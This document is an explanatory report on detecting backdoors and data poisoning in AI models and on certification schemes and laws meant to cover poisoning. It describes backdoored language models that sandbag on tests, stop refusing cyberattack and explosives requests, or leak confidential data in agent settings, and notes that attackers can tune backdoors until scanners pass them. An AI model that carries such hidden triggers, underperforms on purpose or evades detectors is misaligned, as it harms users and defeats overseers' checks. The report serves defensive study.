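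Microsoft lists further limits on its security blog. The scanner doesn't work on models that customers can reach only over the internet, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The company tested the scanner only on language models and recommends using it as one defence among several.

The method also assumes that somebody planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted theirs during pretraining, where the 250 poisoned documents were a tiny part of the text. It is an open question whether a model would reveal such documents as readily as it reveals poisoned fine-tuning data.

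### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

A trigger can be a topic or a tone instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. The paper also tries the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner, letting the model write 512 short texts without giving it a question. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have activated it. This suggests that the leaked text may be of little help in finding such triggers, though the paper didn't test the full scanner.

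In its own method, the team fine-tunes a second, clean model, preferably one built on the same base as the suspect, to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts don't trigger the backdoor, this reference model learns only the suspect's normal processing. The team then runs both models on several hundred groups of prompts and ranks the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

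The difference is often large even for prompts that only resemble the trigger. *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* explains that a well-made backdoor has to distinguish real triggers from similar text, which the reference model never learned to do. Ordinary Harry Potter prompts scored about six standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, although none activated the backdoor. In a model trained to do badly on tests, multiple-choice questions scored nearly 13 standard deviations above the average.

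An auditor could use such a ranking to decide where to look. In two models whose trigger was a random string, the method couldn't recover the string, but requests about cyberattacks and explosives stood out because the backdoor stopped the models from refusing them. A clean model fine-tuned for comparison produced lower scores and no clear pattern.

The method is still far from giving a pass-or-fail result. A person has to interpret the ranking, and the team has tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the reference model came from a different family, scores for the trigger itself fell to 3 or 4 standard deviations, from about 7 to 10. A reader of the post raised the more basic problem that if the reference has the same backdoor, there is no difference to detect. That could easily happen if both models descend from one poisoned base model.

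### Checking fine-tuning add-ons

Many publishers distribute a LoRA adapter, the small add-on that low-rank fine-tuning produces, instead of a whole fine-tuned model. The user then combines the adapter with a base model. Because adapters are small and numerous, they are well suited to automated screening. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike published *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, which presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

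*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* describes a detector that screens add-ons for backdoors using their weights alone. An add-on is a set of tables of numbers that the software adds to the base model's weights. A standard calculation splits each table into separate directions of change and gives the size of the change in each, called a singular value. Sizes of 9, 1, 1 and 1 mean that most of the change lies in one direction, while 3, 3, 3 and 3 mean that it is spread evenly. The detector calculates statistics of this kind and flags add-ons that differ from the normal pattern.

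The detector correctly classified 97% of a collection of 400 clean and 100 poisoned add-ons for one version of Llama, with false alarms on fewer than 2% of the clean ones. Calling every add-on clean would have been right 80% of the time. A fuller version of the paper (2026) reports that the detector clearly separated clean from poisoned add-ons for three base models. The researchers needed 400 harmless add-ons for each model to establish what was normal, and a buyer with an unusual base model may not have that many.

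A tester can also run the combined model on suspicious inputs. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a backdoor to respond to a reference to one RFC (a numbered internet standards document) and found that a reference to any RFC activated it. So a tester would not need the right number, but would still need to think of trying RFCs.

Neither check says anything about the base model. If that contains the backdoor, the add-on's weights can look perfectly normal.

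### Five years of competitions: TrojAI

The largest public test of backdoor detectors is TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues wrote its final report. The US standards institute NIST and other evaluators trained sets of clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted detectors, which had to classify models the teams had never seen.

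Two approaches did best. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights. It is fast, but it worked less well on large models and needs examples of both clean and backdoored models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that causes the hidden response. It takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful. The table gives the best AUC a trigger-inversion team achieved in selected rounds.

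| Task | Date of round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions about a text | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Locating objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Moving through a simulated world | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Recognising malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Generating text with a large language model | April 2024 | 1.00 |

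These scores don't carry over from one task to the next, because the teams had to do substantial work to adapt a detector to each. A perfect AUC means only that some cut-off separates backdoored models from clean ones, and somebody still has to choose that cut-off before knowing which models are backdoored.

BAIT, from a team led by Purdue University, was one of the detectors with a perfect score in the language-model round. It looks for the attacker's fixed response instead of the trigger. For example, the response might be "Michael! He is the best!" If BAIT adds "Michael" to the end of each of 20 unrelated prompts, a clean model will continue in many different ways, but the backdoored one will tend towards the same next words. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and flags the model if some continuation is consistently too likely.

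In the Purdue team's own tests on 125 language models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues got worse results with it on the models they had poisoned. It detected about 43%, 77% and 92% of backdoors in three model families and failed to finish within 24 hours on a fourth. Bullwinkel and colleagues' own scanner did better on all four, though they had an obvious interest in that comparison.

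In TrojAI's language-model round, every backdoored model had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. Four detectors scored perfectly. When evaluators later tested those four on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. The same kind of change had typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05 in an earlier round with question-answering models. The weakness matters because an attacker who can try a trigger hundreds of times may only need a backdoor that works half the time.

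Probe performance also depended on where the attacker's response appeared in the poisoned training text. At their best layer, probes reached an average AUC of 0.998 when the response came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

TrojAI also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a trigger. If a detector flags such a model, the weakness is real but isn't evidence of poisoning.

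Reese and colleagues conclude that there is still no solution for removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model. They describe large language models as a security crisis because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

### A detector with a statistical guarantee

Most backdoor detectors come with a success rate measured in experiments. CBD, a detector for image classifiers that Xiang, Xiong and Li introduced in 2023, was the first to come with a guarantee. It adds random noise to a few pictures from each class and records how the model classifies them. A backdoored classifier tends to assign noisy pictures of very different things to the attacker's chosen class unusually often.

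To set the threshold, the tester trains a set of clean classifiers for the same task and measures them the same way. CBD flags the suspect model if it scores higher than 95 of 100 clean classifiers, which limits false alarms to roughly 5%. This works only if the suspect model, when clean, would behave like the comparison classifiers.

CBD is also guaranteed to detect an attack if the trigger alters the picture only slightly and keeps working when noise is added. Among attacks that used small random patterns as triggers and worked more than 90% of the time, CBD detected all of those on traffic signs and could guarantee detection of 98%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it detected 72% and could guarantee detection of 40%.

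The proofs about training bound the effect of a given number of poisoned examples, whereas CBD's guarantee depends on the trigger, which the tester doesn't know. A certificate could state which triggers the test would have caught, but not that the attacker used one of them.

### Agents and other hard cases

Detectors have done worse against some backdoors in AI agents. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes agents that leaked confidential information when a specific condition was met. Two guardrail models, which check an agent's inputs or outputs for signs of harm, and one weight-based defence all failed to detect or prevent the behaviour. The harmful steps can look like normal work, since agents often have good reasons to open files and send data.

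A scanner can also miss a backdoor because it looks for signs of a different attack. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports on Lazarus, which implants a backdoor through small changes to a model without retraining it. Microsoft's scanner relies on memorised training examples, and a backdoor made this way may leave none. A scan can also miss a backdoor that activates only on specific hardware if the scan runs on a different machine, as The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) shows in its report on CertiK's demonstration.

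### What an alarm or a pass is worth

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. For example, a company might scan 10,000 models, ten of which have a backdoor. If the scanner detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models, it will flag about nine models with backdoors and 100 clean ones.

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
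| Clean | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only nine of the 109 alarms, about 8%, are real. Rejecting all the flagged models may be reasonable if plenty of others are available, but accusing their publishers of an attack would usually be wrong.

If the scanner catches 90% of backdoors made with this attacker's method, a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 0.01% (one in 9,891). If it catches none of them, the chance remains about 0.1% after a pass.

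There are good reasons to doubt that the 90% would hold. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that detectors with high accuracy on standard benchmarks did significantly worse when the attacker trained the backdoor more or less intensively than usual. Attackers can also run any published scanner on their own model and adjust the backdoor until the model passes, which tests on backdoors made with a standard recipe don't account for.

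A second scanner helps most if it works differently from the first. Suppose the company rescans the 109 flagged models with a scanner that has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes. The second scanner would flag about eight of the nine backdoored models and one of the 100 clean ones, so about 89% of its alarms would be real. But if both scanners look for memorised text, they will probably make many of the same mistakes.

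To lower the risk that a backdoored model passes, the company should instead run the second scanner on the models that the first one cleared. A detector that analyses weights might catch a backdoor that left no memorised text. The second scan would also produce more false alarms.

The starting figure of ten in 10,000 is an assumption, and no survey has established the real one. A buyer should assume a higher figure for a model from an unknown account than for one from a publisher with good records, so a clean scan is weaker reassurance about the model from the unknown account.

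### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detectors can't find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from any practical test. They gave two constructions with different guarantees.

One kind of backdoor works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a hidden check that reads part of the input, such as tiny variations in pixel brightness, as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible amount of testing will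 find one.

This proof doesn't cover a tester who can read the weights, because the hidden check might be visible there. The other construction covers such a tester, but only for particular kinds of simple network, in which the trainer draws one layer of weights at random and trains only what follows. A dishonest trainer draws those random weights with a secret pattern. The proof shows that telling the resulting network from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data, would be as hard as solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable.

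A certifier therefore can't promise that a scanner will find every backdoor in every model, although the scanners described above have found many. The proofs also assume that the attacker controls the training itself. They don't show that someone who can only slip 250 documents into a training set could create an undetectable backdoor.

In the second construction, the trainer cheats only in choosing the random numbers. If the buyer or an auditor supplies those numbers and checks that the trainer used them, the trainer can't hide a pattern in them. An auditor can therefore use training records to rule out this backdoor, which can't be done by examining the finished model.

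### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it. The user gives the model random inputs instead of the attacker's input, and works out the answer from its responses.

For example, suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and numbers wrap around after 99, so that 100 becomes 0. The correct answer for 7 is 21, but a backdoor makes the model answer 50. The user picks a random number, say 58, and asks about 58 and about 7 + 58 = 65. The model answers 74 and 95, which are correct after wrapping around. The user subtracts to get 95 − 74 = 21, the correct answer for 7, without ever asking the model about 7.

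Each of the two questions, taken alone, is a random number. If the model is wrong on 1% of all numbers, there is at most a 2% chance that either answer is wrong. By repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result, the user can make an error very unlikely, however well the attacker hid the backdoor.

The method works because the user knows how the correct answers for different inputs are related. The paper proves its results for tasks whose true answers are close to certain well-structured functions, such as linear or polynomial ones. Nobody has shown that a diagnosis from a chest X-ray or a good reply to a customer has this kind of structure. For example, there is no obvious way to add a random X-ray to a patient's, diagnose the sum, and subtract the random X-ray's diagnosis to get the patient's.

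Reese and colleagues credit Goldwasser's work with showing that mitigating backdoors could be practical even where detecting them is not. TrojAI held rounds on mitigation in its last year. The methods in those rounds reduced the threat, but users still couldn't be sure that a treated model was clean.

In 2026, Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can block every prompt that would make a model misbehave. The proof applies to poisoned and unpoisoned models alike, so it can't settle whether an auditor could find a backdoor in a particular weights file or whether a training method withstands poisoned data. But a backdoor trigger in a language model is usually part of a prompt, so a buyer who relies on a filter instead of examining a suspect model has no guarantee that the filter will block the trigger.

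## Which standards and certificates cover poisoning

As of late 2026, no certification body seems to offer a certificate that a model is free of poisoning. This is based on six schemes: the European standard EN 304 223, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls (the Alliance is an industry association), the AI security certification from HITRUST (a US certification organisation), the AI agent certificate AIUC-1, and the draft European standard prEN 18282. A small laboratory or national programme outside these six could be selling one. A buyer offered such a certificate should ask which threat model and numerical limit it specifies.

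The six schemes mostly concern precautions. An assessor checks that a company keeps records, controls access and runs tests. These practices make poisoning harder but don't establish that a particular set of weights is free of poisoning.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What it requires on poisoning | Who checks | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | A model or system, and the organisations that build and run it | Records of public training data, hashes of released model components, security tests | The developer or an outside assessor; ETSI has a guide for them, TS 104 216 | That the recorded data are clean |
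| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Processes for data quality and provenance | Certification bodies, many of them accredited | Anything about one model's weights |
| Cloud Security Alliance controls | A model provider and a sample of its models | Signed weights, tests against poisoning | Independent auditors, or the company itself in a self-assessment | That the tests could have found a backdoor |
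| HITRUST AI certification | A deployed system | Checks of training data for poisoned samples, hash checks on downloads | Outside assessors; HITRUST issues the certificate | How many poisoned samples the checks missed |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent | No control that names training data poisoning in a January 2026 list | AIUC runs the tests; an auditor it has accredited reviews the evidence | That the model inside the agent has no backdoor |
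| prEN 18282 (draft) | A high-risk AI system | Measures against data and model poisoning, and poisoning tests | The provider or an official assessment body, depending on the use | That the system would withstand every attack |

### EN 304 223: records, hashes and tests

ETSI EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. In ETSI standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and this difference is important for poisoning.

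When a model is trained on public data, "discovery of poisoned data is likely to occur after training (if at all)", according to the standard. Developers therefore *shall* document how they obtained such data, where it came from and how the model uses it. The record *should* include at least the source of the data, such as its web address, and the date and time of collection. A developer who hears about an attack can then check whether the poisoned pages are in its training set.

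Suppose a researcher finds that a website carried the 250 SUDO documents from Souly and colleagues for two weeks in March. A developer that recorded the address and time of every page it collected could quickly list the ones it took from that site in those weeks. But recording the address and time is only recommended, so another developer could arguably meet the requirement with an entry such as "public web crawl, spring 2026", which would not identify those pages. Even the more detailed record helps only after someone has noticed the attack.

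The requirement on weights is firmer. Developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others, so a buyer can check that a downloaded file matches the one released. Developers, data custodians and the organisations that run AI systems must also keep their data and models under version control and protect them from unauthorised access.

The standard's supply-chain rules allow a company to use a poorly documented or poorly secured model. The company "shall be able to justify their decision to use such models or components", for example because nobody else supplies one. It must also assess the risk, put mitigating controls in place and share its justification with end-users. Before using a released model, developers and operators "shall re-run evaluations" on it. This would catch a model that performs worse than advertised, but the standard doesn't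 specify which evaluations, so a company could rerun general benchmarks, on which Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored as well as the clean ones.

The testing requirements have similar gaps. Developers must ensure that every model they release has "been tested as part of a security assessment process", and operators must test again before deployment. Using independent testers and including data poisoning in the threat model are recommended but not required. No provision calls for a backdoor scanner or a robustness certificate, so a developer can comply without checking for a backdoor trigger.

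The assessment guide, TS 104 216, explains how to evaluate an AI system against these provisions. It should make different assessors' findings easier to compare, but it doesn't create a certificate. Either an outside laboratory or the developer itself could claim that a product "conforms to EN 304 223", so the buyer has to ask who did the assessment.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the Cloud Security Alliance

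ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines with which an organisation governs its use of AI. Its annex includes controls on acquiring data, checking their quality and recording their provenance. The organisation decides which controls apply to it and explains any exclusions in a statement of applicability. A buyer who cares about poisoning should ask for this statement, because the certificate alone won't show whether the organisation excluded a control on data.

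ISO/IEC 42001 is the only scheme in the table with a well-established chain of accreditation. The certification company BSI, for example, is accredited for it by ANAB in the United States, RvA in the Netherlands and UKAS in Britain. The auditor examines the developer's management system. If the developer of LungView, the invented X-ray software, has a written procedure for recording where its images come from and follows it, that is good evidence for the certificate. The auditor doesn't have to find out whether someone at one of the hospitals altered 40 images before sending them. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the standard as broad, covering many more risks than cybersecurity.

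The Cloud Security Alliance's own controls cover more of the technical work. Under its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), auditors of a company that trains and distributes models should check that its security baseline addresses data poisoning. They should also check that the company signs its weights and training snapshots, keeps them under version control and validates them before deployment, and that it runs tests against poisoning and acts on the findings. The controls call for an independent audit at least once a year.

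These are sensible checks, and the one on signed snapshots covers the training period, when an insider could otherwise swap the model's weights. But the guidelines on testing don't name a method or a pass mark. A provider could say that it tests for poisoning whether it runs several scanners on every release or just plants a few crude backdoors in a copy of its model and finds them again.

Auditors also work from samples. They list the models the company developed or changed during the period, check the list against the training logs to make sure it is complete, and then examine the documents for a representative selection. They might therefore give the company a favourable report without examining the documents for the model a buyer uses.

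The annual audit may also rely on other certificates, because the guidelines state that auditors should obtain existing reports under schemes such as SOC 2 (a US report on a service company's controls) and ISO/IEC 42001. If the auditor relies on an ISO certificate for data handling, a buyer who holds both documents has less independent evidence than it seems. The alliance's assurance programme, STAR, accepts self-assessments as well as third-party assessments, so an entry in its public register doesn't necessarily mean an outsider has checked anything.

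### HITRUST: checking training data for poisoned samples

HITRUST comes closest to requiring a search for poison. Its certification covers 13 threats, including data poisoning, model poisoning and compromised third-party datasets or models. A system must meet 27 requirements if it follows hand-written rules, 36 if it is a predictive model such as LungView, and 41 if it is a generative model. A few more apply if the training data or the model is confidential, up to a maximum of 44.

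Four of these requirements directly concern poisoning. HITRUST's draft manual requires the organisation to check data for training, fine-tuning and retrieval before use, looking for "suspicious unexpected values or patterns", and to remove what it finds. The check can be statistical, manual or automated. Another requirement is to verify the hashes or signatures of the models, datasets and software the organisation downloads. The organisation must also keep a catalogue of trusted data sources and review it at least every six months.

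The last of the four concerns the training method. At least twice a year, and after any security incident, the organisation must consider whether its models need extra protection against poisoning. HITRUST's example is randomized smoothing, the noise-based method behind some robustness certificates. The organisation must then implement whatever it decides is necessary, but it also meets the requirement if it concludes in writing that nothing more is needed.

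An assessor scores the data check by examining the organisation's policy and procedure for it, looking for evidence that staff carry it out, and reviewing how the organisation measures and manages it. The requirement sets no minimum detection rate, so a filter that catches only 5% of poisoned samples could pass, as long as the organisation runs it and deletes what it flags. A statistical check might well flag the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, but it probably wouldn't flag the number lists in *Homeopathic Learning*, which taught a model to answer in German even though they contained no German.

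HITRUST certifies only deployed systems, not software that is "built but not installed", so a developer that publishes weights for others to download can't get a certificate for them. The certificate goes to the company that puts the model into a product, which often knows much less about the training data than the developer does.

HITRUST lets a company inherit results from its supplier's assessment, at least in part, for 25 of the 44 requirements. In HITRUST's example, a company that analyses customer reviews with OpenAI's GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning, would probably want to inherit the controls on training data from OpenAI. This works only if the supplier has had those controls assessed and takes part in the inheritance programme, so a company that builds on weights from an unknown Hugging Face account cannot inherit them.

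HITRUST's *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition* announces that companies can now get the AI certification by itself, whereas they previously had to combine it with a broader security assessment. It reports that the requirements cover over 97% of adversarial techniques and that 99.62% of HITRUST-certified environments have been free of breaches. The 97% means that HITRUST found a relevant requirement for nearly every known technique, not that the requirements stop 97% of attacks. The breach figure covers certified environments of every kind, and a backdoor that nobody has noticed wouldn't appear in it. HITRUST's *Addressing the AI Security Chasm* warns that a control can work exactly as designed and still become less effective against new threats.

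### AIUC-1: testing what an agent does

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, which can call software tools, move data and carry out transactions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it involves testing the product. According to *AIUC-1 Explained* by Mindgard, a company that sells such testing, an agent goes through more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, the certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent has to pass further technical tests every quarter to keep it.

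LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists the 49 controls in the January 2026 version, and none of them names the poisoning of training data. Four come close:

- B001 requires outside experts to test the agent against adversarial inputs and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.
- B008 protects the environment in which the model runs with encryption and access controls.
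- E006 requires the agent's vendor to investigate the companies that supply its models, including how they handle data and security.
- E017 requires a collection of model cards and datasheets, which may describe the training data.

An unofficial summary by Open Cybersecurity differs on two of these. It lists data poisoning among the tests under B001 and includes verification of the model's integrity under B008. The two accounts could reflect different versions of the standard, or one could be a loose paraphrase. A buyer for whom this matters should ask AIUC for the current wording and ask the auditor which tests were run.

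Even with poisoning on the list, 5,000 scenarios would be a weak test for a backdoor triggered by one particular phrase. The tests are better suited to attacks through documents and web pages that the agent reads, since testers can write those themselves.

The certificate also covers less than a buyer may assume. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who teaches at the SANS Institute, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. If the vendor replaces the model inside the agent, AIUC's next quarterly test could be nearly three months away. Control C002 requires internal tests, but only for changes that need formal approval.

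### The dispute over AIUC's independence

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents that pass. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. If the certificate were hard to get, AIUC would have fewer customers for both the certificate and the insurance.

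Critics can also object to the steps of an assessment. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), published by Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's controls, help the vendor close them, and then test the result. The auditor reviews the evidence only after that. Under the international rules for certifying management systems, a certification body may not also work as its client's consultant, because it would be judging its own advice.

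Schellman addresses part of this concern by acting only as an assessor. It doesn't advise the vendors it audits, so it has no advice of its own to defend. That separates the audit of documents from the consulting, but the technical tests, which distinguish AIUC-1 from other certificates, remain with AIUC. The vendor also chooses and pays the auditor. Zeltser notes that auditors competing for clients with promises of "fast and easy" work have threatened the credibility of SOC reports, and that the same competition could affect how closely an AIUC-1 auditor examines the evidence.

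A buyer could also assume that BSI's accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 cover AIUC-1. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the audit of operational controls for AIUC-1 and gives the company's three accreditations, all for ISO/IEC 42001, as a reason to choose it. The accreditation for AIUC-1 comes from AIUC, and no national accreditation body backs it.

AIUC's founders reject the comparison with rating agencies because AIUC loses money when a certified agent causes an insured loss, whereas a rating agency lost little when a bond it had rated highly defaulted. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that the arrangement is meant to create this financial incentive. Vendors whose agents pass the audit could also get better insurance terms, just as drivers pay less if their cars have airbags. Kvist presents insurance as a middle way between government regulation, which is hard to get right,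 and voluntary promises, which AI companies have already begun to abandon.

The strength of this reply depends on whose money is at risk. Mindgard cites press reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. AIUC designs the policies and sets the prices, while a partner such as Beazley issues them and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on how large the losses are. Suppose it receives 20% of $10 million in premiums, plus another 5% if losses stay low. A $50 million claim would then cost the insurer $50 million, while AIUC would lose a $500,000 bonus and perhaps some future business. AIUC would still have a reason to be careful, but a much weaker one than the insurer's.

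AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the best general case for insurance. It argues that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest, and that compulsory liability insurance would make insurers stake their own capital on their risk assessments. This supports AIUC's basic idea. It also suggests that the insurer that pays the claims should choose the tester, to remedy the conflict.

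The incentive is probably even weaker for poisoning. Insurers learn from claims, and a motor insurer sees thousands of accidents a year. A backdoor, however, may cause no loss for years and then affect every customer whose agent uses the same base model. Even then, investigators may never identify the backdoor as the cause. An insurer could therefore price cover for hallucinations and leaked data sensibly long before it could do the same for poisoning.

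The tests still have some value, because a vendor that has passed them has faced more adversarial testing than one that holds only a management certificate. But a buyer should treat the results as coming from a party with a stake in them, and should look for other evidence about poisoning.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act explicitly covers poisoning. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning and model poisoning.

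The article has two large gaps. The words "where appropriate" let a provider argue that a measure doesn't suit its system. The duty also concerns third parties, so it applies poorly to a developer who plants a backdoor in its own model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a backdoor could be undetectable.

The Act leaves the technical details to standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC with the number prEN 18282, is meant to supply them for Article 15(5). It has separate clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning, and each goes through the five kinds of measure in turn. For LungView, they could look like this:

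| Kind of measure | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Hospitals hash each X-ray before sending it | The developer accepts only signed base models |
| Detect | Staff look for labels that disagree with a second radiologist's | The developer runs a backdoor scanner on the base model |
| Respond | The developer suspends the affected version and warns hospitals | The same |
| Resolve | The developer removes the images and retrains | The developer retrains from a different base model |
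| Control | A radiologist reads every X-ray, whatever LungView's answer | The same |

The last row covers controls, which the draft defines as measures that limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack. A control can therefore help even if the developer never finds the poison. For example, a hospital that has a radiologist read every X-ray limits the harm a backdoor can do.

The draft also defines data poisoning more broadly than most of the research does, because it includes tampering with data that a system uses or looks up while answering. Malicious documents planted in a search index would count. A provider that protected only its training set would therefore address only part of what the draft calls poisoning.

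The standard's verification requirements include a clause on "poisoning resistance testing", and another clause covers acceptance criteria. These clauses could be the most useful part of the standard, because the other schemes mostly let the company choose the test. But the clause on poisoning tests is less than a page long, so it has little room for a detailed method.

Under one of the draft's principles, a provider can use alternative measures where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, and justify them in the technical documentation. For example, the developer of a large language model could explain that nobody can yet prove a useful certified radius for pretraining, and rely on data records and access controls instead. Another principle states that the draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". A certificate based on the draft would show that a provider had taken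 measures that were appropriate given the state of the art.

### When the European rules apply, and who checks

In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC sent the draft standard *prEN 18282* to their members for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment. CEN's catalogue still lists it as a draft and warns that it may change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard. A vendor who advertises compliance with "EN 18282" today is therefore claiming to meet a standard that doesn't exist yet. Once CEN and CENELEC have approved a final version and the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, the law will presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the requirements it covers.

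The kind of system determines whether an outsider checks it. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it conforms. A program that ranks job applicants would normally fall into this group. For biometric systems, the provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, which is an assessment organisation designated by a member state. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the assessment follows those laws. LungView would normally need a notified body, because software that informs a diagnosis usually needs one under the rules for medical devices.

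The buyer of a system in the first group will therefore often receive a declaration from the provider with no outside opinion on poisoning.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment to the Act, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month. LungView's developer has until the later date to comply with Article 15(5), although the rules for medical devices already apply. The delay gives the standards bodies more time to finish prEN 18282. A hospital buying X-ray software in 2027 therefore can't assume that anyone has checked it against the Act's requirement on poisoning.

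### Audits in Illinois and under the White House accord

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The audits under this law, SB 315, start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. They will probably cover poisoning only in part. Similar laws in California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework, and an auditor who checks whether a company follows its framework will look for poisoning only if the framework covers it.

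Of the defences against poisoning, protection of the weights is the most likely to be covered. California's SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification, which is one way to poison a model. If an Illinois auditor examines a similar commitment, buyers will learn something about whether an intruder or employee could have edited the weights, but perhaps nothing about poisoned web pages in the training data. These laws were written for catastrophic risks, and a backdoor that makes a model favour one aircraft maker over another would hardly count as one. The audit requirement also does not apply to the many smaller companies that fine-tune and resell models.

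The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until then, a buyer has no basis for assuming that the audits will cover poisoning.

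## Which companies audit models for poisoning, and how to commission an audit

A buyer who can't wait for those rules can hire an auditor now. About ten security companies advertise work on poisoning or backdoors, but some of that work is meant to find other problems, and buyers can't reliably tell which from the product names.

### Four services with similar names

A file scan looks for malicious code. Some model files can contain programs as well as weights, so loading one can run an attacker's commands on the buyer's computer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates this risk from model poisoning. A file scan might well catch the Windows malware that Düzgün found on Hugging Face, but it would pass a poisoned copy of LungView, the invented X-ray software, because that file would contain only ordinary-looking numbers.

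A weights scan looks for learned backdoors, using methods like Microsoft's scanner or the TrojAI detectors. Vendors use the word "backdoor" for both malicious code and learned behaviour, so a buyer has to ask which one a vendor means. Dang, a vice president at the security company HiddenLayer, co-wrote an announcement that the company's Model Scanner would check open models before they entered Microsoft's Azure AI catalogue. One of the checks is "backdoor detection", but the examples given, "arbitrary code execution and network calls", are both about code. Another check analyses the model's layers and tensors (the tables that hold the weights) for tampering or corruption. That might reveal a crude edit to the weights, but a backdoor learned in normal training leaves a file that is neither corrupt nor altered.

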